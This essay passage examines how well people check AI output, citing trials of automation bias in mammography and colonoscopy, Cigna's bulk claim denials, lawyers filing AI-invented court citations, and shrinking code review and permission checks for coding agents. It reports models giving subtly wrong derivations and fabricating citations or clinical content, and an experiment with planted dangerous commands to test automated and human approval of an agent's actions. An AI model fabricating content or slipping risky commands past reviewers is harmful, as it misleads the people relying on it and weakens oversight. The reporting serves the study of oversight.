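Expertise still helped with the weaker models. Two of them applied formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space unchanged to a four-dimensional problem, and Chandra and colleagues thought an expert would see such mistakes at once. They considered Opus's errors subtle. In one, Opus used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data the question specified, so a reader who knew the paper would have recognized the figures and been reassured.

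*PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, cautions that a matching number alone does not establish that the argument behind an answer is valid, so a physicist who wants to build on the derivation still has to read it. Outside a test set, there is usually no number to match. To get one, a physicist has to work the problem independently, which may take a day, to check an answer that cost Astra's user less than $3.

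## Medicine: does a doctor who checks the machine improve the result?

Doctors often learn whether they were right, but an insurance office seldom learns whether its letters were. A biopsy shows whether a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, and a cancer registry records tumours that were missed on the X-ray. Medical researchers can therefore measure how much a human check helps, and in Sweden they have run a breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women.

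Studies of doctors who use AI measure different things. In some, researchers deliberately give doctors wrong AI advice to see how much harm it does. Others follow every patient to measure whether the AI helps more than it harms on average. A few test doctors without the AI after they have worked with it for months. An AI that badly misleads doctors whenever it is wrong can still improve care if it is seldom wrong.

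### When the advice is wrong

Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) since the 1990s. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined cancers that such software had left unmarked. People who read the mammograms without the software detected 46% of these cancers, while those who used it detected 21%. The people who used it seem to have taken a missing mark as evidence that the breast was healthy.

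Later experiments repeated the result. According to *The message matters*, people miss more cancers when an aid fails to highlight them than when they have no aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately chose examinations with many AI errors, so the study measures how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, not how often that happens in practice.

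Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

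Those falls overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice. Even a sensible radiologist would do worse with wrong advice, since a source that is usually right deserves some weight. The studies of unmarked cancers compare readers with and without the aid, so they are better evidence that the aid itself did harm. Doctors also trust human experts this way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

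Expertise gives some protection, though how much depends on the task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak spots that bulge from an artery. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings with or without the AI. This fits the view that many people follow wrong advice because they cannot judge it, although each group made only 30 such readings.

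Language models give written advice, which can include reasons as well as a finding. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

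Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the three flawed ones by about 28 points. The training did not prevent this loss, but we can't tell whether it helped because the trial had no untrained doctors. The trial also had no group without AI, the same weakness as the Dratsch study.

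In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. Doctors first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

In 48 cases the doctor started out right and the model was wrong. Doctors who saw no support for the model in its sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These doctors looked at the citations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their checks sometimes led them to the wrong conclusion. This comparison was not randomised, however, and a doctor who already half-believed the model may have read its sources more generously. *AI Consilium*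 (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

In most of these experiments the machine is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Studies with rarer errors find milder effects. In a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Adopting the wrong prediction made pathologists less accurate in only 12 of those 120. They might have got some of the other 108 wrong without the AI, so the figure of 12 may understate how often they followed it. Even so, one in ten is far below what the mammogram experiments suggest.

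In another trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually spotted these and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that commented on clinicians' notes during ordinary practice in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the tool had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them. More than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final record, although the clinician was supposed to stop them. In 118 encounters, however, a danger in the clinician's first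 notes was gone from the final version. The tool may therefore have removed more dangers than it added, but the panel had no clinics without the tool for comparison.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers without AI.

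*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes AI-supported reading in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the software's marks, then switched the marks on. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

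The table combines whole-trial results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

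| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They made 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 under the usual system.

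The difference in interval cancers is less certain. Lund University announced 12% fewer with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the reduced workload. The result meets that standard but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The 76 extra cancers also don't necessarily mean that 76 more women were helped. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally healthy. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and doctors may simply have found them earlier. Some might never have caused harm. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

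Still, MASAI is a counterexample to the claim that labour-saving AI must make care worse. Doctorow imagines a hospital that fires nine in ten radiologists and has the rest sign off on the AI's diagnoses. The Swedish service cut the work of reading mammograms by nearly half, and by every measure so far its patients did at least as well as those screened without AI.

### Why this was not rubber-stamping

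The radiologists in MASAI made their own diagnoses rather than approving a machine's, and the AI mostly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist who reads an image before switching on the AI's marks has to give it some attention, much like the people in Buçinca's experiment who answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. This is also close to the arrangement Doctorow says he would welcome, except that he expected it to cost the hospital money.

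Lång and colleagues also used automation bias on purpose. They showed readers the risk score from the start to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A score of 3 should make a reader slower to raise a false alarm, and a score of 10 should make them quicker to suspect cancer. In signal detection theory, this means the score moves the reader's threshold for objecting in the right direction. The design also fits the economic view of checking, because it assigns the second reader to the images where errors are most likely.

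The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the flagged women. Among the first 80,000 women, they did not recall 301 of the 490 who were flagged. If they had followed every flag, the AI group would have had 35% more recalls.

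Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI had caused no harmful automation bias. But that rate reflects only commission errors. A reader who relaxes because of a low score may miss a cancer, an omission error that shows up later as an interval cancer. The 2026 results remove most of this worry, though an interval-cancer total that is no worse could still include a few cancers that a reader would have seen without the reassuring score.

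The trial saved work by reducing the number of readings, and its design did not require radiologists to read faster. Lång and colleagues assume about 50 examinations an hour, or 72 seconds each, under either system. The results may not apply to a hospital that uses the same software to set a higher quota, or to one with less experienced staff, since 14 of the 16 radiologists in the trial had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

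Radiologists' attitude to the AI may also change. Hernström and colleagues note that the radiologists in the trial, apart from its leader, did not learn the early results until recruitment had ended, so they were using an AI with no proven record. Many Swedish regions are now introducing such systems, and radiologists elsewhere in the country know that the AI did well in the trial. Lång and colleagues warned in their first report that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time.

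### Skill after a period with AI

A doctor needs the skill to find a growth unaided even if the AI is always switched on, because someone has to notice what the AI misses. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades when a machine does the work. The best-known test of this in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

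*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors performed 795 in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of roughly one patient in 17.

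This was an observational study, so nobody assigned doctors to use AI or to go without it. Sánchez notes that the decline could also come from a trend that had already begun, a change in the kind of patients, or the season. Budzyń's team adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the decline remained. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have lost a habit and searched less actively on days without the AI's boxes on the screen. That would fit an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, which found that doctors' eyes travel less when they have the software.

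*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) can help separate the two. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

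| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. This range narrowly excludes the 31% fall that Budzyń's team estimated, but a smaller fall is still possible.

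Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did worse without AI while still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. They suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is plausible, and it would mean the problem is one of attention more than ability. But the loss could still persist at a hospital that keeps using the software.

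Another reason the experienced Norwegians may have lost nothing is that the software did not help them, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The researchers also counted only larger growths, and the Polish decline might have been mainly in small ones.

Other studies provide some evidence against deskilling but don't rule it out. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors maintained their detection rates in examinations without AI, but the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the comparison was retrospective and included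 only six doctors. One worrying result and several mild ones are not enough to show how ten years of daily use would affect doctors' skills.

### Are two heads better than the better one?

A doctor who checks an AI's output improves the result only if the two together do better than the AI alone. A hospital can't establish this just by showing that doctors do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, in medicine and many other fields, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

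On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all used weaker AI than doctors have now, and in many the participants were not experts.

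Trials with doctors and language models have mostly followed this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests an explanation that nobody has tested directly. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one. Checking a diagnosis therefore takes about as long as making it, and Doctorow's argument about cost is strongest in such cases.

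Doctors have done better in later trials. *AI Consilium* summarises two of them. In one, GPT-4 helped doctors manage patients' care, though they took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors received its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that language models help clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and Wang's team warned of bias in the studies and a tendency to publish favourable results.

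The study by Chanda and colleagues shows where a pair loses its advantage, because the published counts are enough to reconstruct what the doctors' review did. The 46 doctors made 736 decisions:

| | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the model's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| The model alone | 644 | 87.5% |

The model made 92 errors, and the doctors corrected 31 of them by keeping their own correct answers. But they also finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the model was right. In 61 of these, they started with a wrong answer and did not take the model's advice, and in the other six they abandoned a correct answer. Review therefore added 36 errors overall, though it would look successful to anyone who counted only the errors the doctors caught.

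A doctor working with a model beats the model alone only if the doctor can tell which answer is right when they disagree. In 219 decisions, exactly one of the two was right at first, and it was the model in 171 (78%). The doctors ended up with the right answer in 141 (64%). To improve on the model, they would have had to choose correctly more than 78% of the time, and that threshold rises as models become more accurate. The study used Llama 4 Scout, which was already well behind the best models when the study appeared.

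### Letting the machine decide some cases alone

If review adds more errors than it removes, a hospital could improve its results by removing the reviewer. Some hospitals have begun to do this for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that checks for retinal damage and gives a result without a specialist. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator.

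The potential saving is larger in breast screening. Lång and colleagues reported that 30,464 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and that radiologists found cancer in six of them. At 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found. If the AI had cleared these women alone, the saving in readings would have risen from 44% to about 81%. Screening would still have found 238 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the group where two radiologists read each examination.

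Radiologists might even read the remaining images more accurately. They would encounter a cancer in about one examination in 39 instead of one in 164, a change that training and goodwill can't produce, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common.

The case against relying on software alone for low-scoring scans starts with the six cancers that radiologists found despite low scores. There may have been others. Some women also come to screening with a lump they have felt. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 440 recalls among those with scores of 1 to 9, and 114 of these were because of symptoms the women had reported. If software checked only the image, a woman with symptoms and a low score would go home unless someone had arranged for her to see a doctor.

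A machine that decides alone may also fail without anyone noticing. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. This is a good reason to test such systems on whole populations, but little reason to rely on a person in the loop. Doctors and nurses were already responding to every alert, but they saw one patient at a time and could not tell how badly the model was doing overall.

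Lång and colleagues give another reason for leaving the final decision to a radiologist: this meets established legal requirements, while the law on AI that reads scans alone is uncertain. A hospital may well need a radiologist's signature for legal reasons, but the signature itself does not help detect cancer.

Hiding the AI's result from radiologists while they read a scan is another way to keep a person involved and avoid most of the bias, because they cannot defer to an answer they have not seen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion. But this arrangement adds a reader where MASAI removed one, so it does little to help a service that is short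 of radiologists.

The case for letting AI decide on the lowest-risk mammograms is already fairly strong, provided somebody keeps checking the results. Reading a sample would be slow, since 5,000 low-scored images might contain only one cancer that a radiologist can find. It takes less work to use a cancer registry to identify women who had a low score and later developed cancer, then have a radiologist check whether the tumour was visible on the old image. Earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in 20% to 30% of interval cancers, and human readers had cleared all of those mammograms.

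## Does pressure to deliver quickly decide how much is checked?

The Swedish screening service saved labour by having fewer radiologists read each mammogram, without asking them to read faster. An employer can also save labour by giving each reviewer more to approve. Insurance, the courts and software offer evidence of how checking changes as workloads rise, although none of it comes from a controlled trial. In each field it helps to know who set the pace, how much work a check took, who bore the loss from a mistake, and whether people with no employer to satisfy checked any better.

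### A second for each denial

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a doctor to deny. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

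At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna allotted four minutes for a different kind of decision, whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Spending four minutes on each PxDx denial would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna had just over 70 doctors on the spreadsheet it used to track their output. One of them denied 121,000 claims in two months, so she would have had less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else.

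Cigna designed a process in which the person who signed these denials had no file to look at and no time to check. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so wandering attention does not explain the denials. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna's process is the clearest case for the view that organisations produce complacency.

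But Cigna had not been checking small claims before, either. A review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claim, so the company found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it was paying every claim for that test without reading it. Checking cost too much under both systems, but the list changed who lost money when nobody checked. Cigna and its clients had been paying for some unnecessary tests, and now patients or their doctors would bear the cost of wrong denials.

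Cigna estimated that listing the nerve test would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 100 of these denials are wrong and each appeal costs $300 to handle. If five people appeal and win, Cigna spends about $2,200 on handling the appeals and paying those claims, compared with $13,500 to pay all 100. Appeals may be rarer than Cigna assumed, since PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials in federal data for 2021.

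Cigna replied that the report was full of errors. The company said PxDx covers about 50 cheap procedures, pays 94% of claims automatically, and applies only after the patient has been treated. It said doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in its network should not bill the patient. It also said its clients receive the savings, its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and the software only matches codes and uses no AI.

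This answer is partly fair, because when a doctor's office has entered the wrong code, resubmitting the claim is quicker than having a Cigna doctor study the file. But the 94% figure doesn't address the complaint, which concerns the other 6%, and Cigna did not publish how many of those denials were wrong. The lack of AI also makes little difference, because reviewers can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as that of a language model.

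ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* accepted that insurers deny claims they should pay but called this a poor example. The case does show that a slower review can also fail. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

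The courts have not settled whether the reviews were lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit against Cigna proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge dismissed six named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that arguments over whether the case can be a class action end in March 2027, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

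### The doctor who would not speed up

Cigna's targets affected individual doctors more directly when they decided whether to approve treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong obtained the monthly spreadsheet that compared doctors' output, and they reproduced 87% of the scores by multiplying the number of cases each doctor handled by the minutes allotted per case, then dividing by the hours worked. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate but did not explain how.

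Debby Day, who had worked there for nearly 15 years, scored below most of her colleagues because she read guidelines, studies and patients' records before deciding. In October 2020 the company told her to score at least 70% or risk losing her job. By the reporters' formula, a doctor who spent every working hour on cases allotted four minutes could reach 70% while averaging about 5 minutes 43 seconds on each. Day thought some cases needed longer. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing a scan of a patient's neck, and Day noticed that the injury was to the hip.

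Other doctors worked faster, and staff called this "click and close", according to Day and another former medical director. A nurse had already drafted the denial, so the doctor could paste it in and move on. One former doctor admitted doing this when there was too much work. Day refused to change her methods even when threatened with dismissal, and she retired in 2022. A target therefore doesn't decide how carefully everyone checks, but in this case it put careful reviewers at risk of losing their jobs.

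Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also denied that pay depended on speed, although Day's manager had written in 2019 that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her. Without that number, her account is good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence that the pressure caused more wrong denials.

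### Invented cases from lawyers with no boss

Lawyers who cite court cases invented by AI are a useful contrast because many have no employer. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. The database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. It had listed just over 410 about a year earlier, when 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* drew on it.

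The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. People representing themselves filed the material in 885 of these, and lawyers filed it in 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. In 2026 there had been 361 by early October, or about nine a week.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. If managers' targets were the main reason lawyers skip checks, we might expect large firms, where partners set targets for younger lawyers, to appear more often.

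However, small firms dominate the American legal profession, and Pfefferkorn does not compare the rate of incidents by firm size. Large firms can also afford librarians and junior staff to check citations, so their scarcity in the data may mean that an organisation can protect against complacency as well as cause it. People without lawyers account for 59% of the American cases, but *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) cites panellists who said that about three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. We therefore can't conclude that these people check less than lawyers do, although hundreds of them failed to check without any employer hurrying them.

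People with no legal training may also be unable to check properly. They can search for a case's name, but judging whether a real case supports the argument takes some legal knowledge. Lawyers have that knowledge, and a basic check takes them little time. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes two minutes to look up, confirming that they all exist takes 40 minutes.

The lawyers often blamed time pressure. One in Indiana cited a three-day deadline and a busy schedule, and one in South Carolina said he had acted in haste. Three days is a short time to write a brief, but it is long enough to look up the citations. Others had been ill or bereaved, and several had trusted a draft by a paralegal, clerk or contractor without opening the cases. Some said they hadn't known that AI invents cases. All of them were explaining themselves to a judge who might punish them, so they had a reason to offer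 an excuse even if they simply hadn't bothered to check.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who could hardly plead ignorance. He led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct what he had written about the cases. "Changing the punctuation was easier," Brinsa remarks. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

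### Have penalties made lawyers check?

When a lawyer files an invented case, the client may lose the argument, and the other side spends hours looking for a decision that doesn't exist. The lawyer bears a loss only if someone notices. Vaquill found a payment above $1 in 158 of the 587 American lawyers' cases, and the median payment was $3,000. If a check takes 40 minutes and that time is worth $200, it is financially worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a $3,000 payment by at least seven percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, which should matter more.

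Fines in the best-known cases have not grown steadily, but some courts have added heavier penalties. A New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023, and a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 in February 2026. In June 2026 another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

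Courts sometimes take a lack of time into account. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Sparing him a fine seems fair, but if courts always spared lawyers in his position, a lawyer would be safer receiving a brief too late to check than receiving it in good time.

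The number of cases has kept rising despite the penalties, but this does not prove that penalties fail. More lawyers are using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented citations. The database records the cases that courts noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake. If AI use tripled while the number of cases doubled, the database would show a steep rise even though lawyers were checking better than before.

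AI also gives the courts more to read. A study described by The Decoder found that by mid-2025, docket entries from plaintiffs without lawyers in the first 180 days of cases were 158% above the pre-AI average. If court staff spend the same total time on these entries as before, each gets about 39% of the time it used to. The link with AI is partly an inference from timing, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the researchers for using an AI-text detector that nobody had tested on legal writing. In court, the people who file documents set the pace, not the reviewer's employer. Saxena's panellists described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a four-hour morning, that allows at most two minutes and 24 seconds per case, the same time the insurance reviewer with 200 letters a day has for each letter.

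### Nearly three times as much code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Programmers traditionally submit changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes become part of the program. Bodkin and colleagues measured how this review has changed in open-source AI projects, whose code and discussions are public. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

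The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. The share of changes that another person reviewed depended on who had submitted them:

| Source of the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, 2025–26 | Human comments per line, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors, no sign of AI use | about 80% | about 80% | 46% of the 2024 rate |
| Contributors, signs of AI use | – | typically about 72% | 36% of the 2024 rate |
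| Accounts with 300 or more changes in a quarter | about 50% | fell below 30% | few changes had any |

The first row is reassuring about whether someone reviewed each change, but reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per line of code. If they had written the same total number of comments while the code grew by 183%, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The actual figures, 36% and 46%, are close to that, which suggests that reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of attention and spread it over much more code.

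Reviewers' comments on other people's code also fell by more than half. This points to overload, because those comments should have fallen less if reviewers were commenting less out of trust in AI. The evidence is imperfect because many contributors use AI without leaving a trace. The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes also disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few prolific people may account for it.

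These findings are all correlations. Reviewers may have read the code as carefully as before and found less to criticise, or left routine comments to automated tools. The projects include both company employees and volunteers, and Bodkin and colleagues did not separate people who had targets from those who didn't. Their figures show that review has not kept up with output, but not that employers' demands are the reason.

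Anthropic has predicted that if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Suppose a team can properly review 100 changes a day and its programmers, using AI, submit 150. After 20 working days, 1,000 changes are waiting, which is two weeks' work for the reviewers. The manager can hire more reviewers, ask for fewer changes, or accept less review. Review won't slow development if the manager accepts less of it.

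There are signs that managers and programmers at the leading AI companies are accepting less human review. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of the models' work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described Anthropic as being at a stage where automatic checks review the code and people step in only for exceptions. These companies compete to release better models, so their staff have a strong reason to hurry. But Selsam's remark suggests that staff may also be losing the knowledge they need to check the work properly, which slower releases alone would not restore.

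Some of a programmer's mistakes affect the programmer, such as a script that crashes on their own computer, and others affect colleagues who maintain the program or customers who use it. The 36 programmers who tested code from an agent had no production target, but they still missed most of the hidden defects.

### Clicking "allow"

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than colleagues do. Claude Code's users could always turn off all the approval questions, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. In August 2026 the company made an automated check, "auto mode", the default for individual and team subscribers. In the company's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them, according to Hyrax, while people refused 13.6%. The check did as well late in a session as early on.

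Fatigue could reasonably explain why people refused fewer commands as a session went on, but another of Anthropic's figures complicates that explanation. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes before it starts a task. The same kind of people, with the same limits on their attention, are responding in both cases. However, a plan arrives once, describes the whole job in ordinary language, and could waste an hour if it is wrong, whereas permission requests arrive constantly and are usually harmless.

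Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex. Some of those who rejected a plan may only have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people caught errors. Still, the difference fits the economic view that people save their attention for decisions where it is likely to matter. The planted commands show that this habit is risky, because a dangerous command can be among the requests people have learned to approve without reading.

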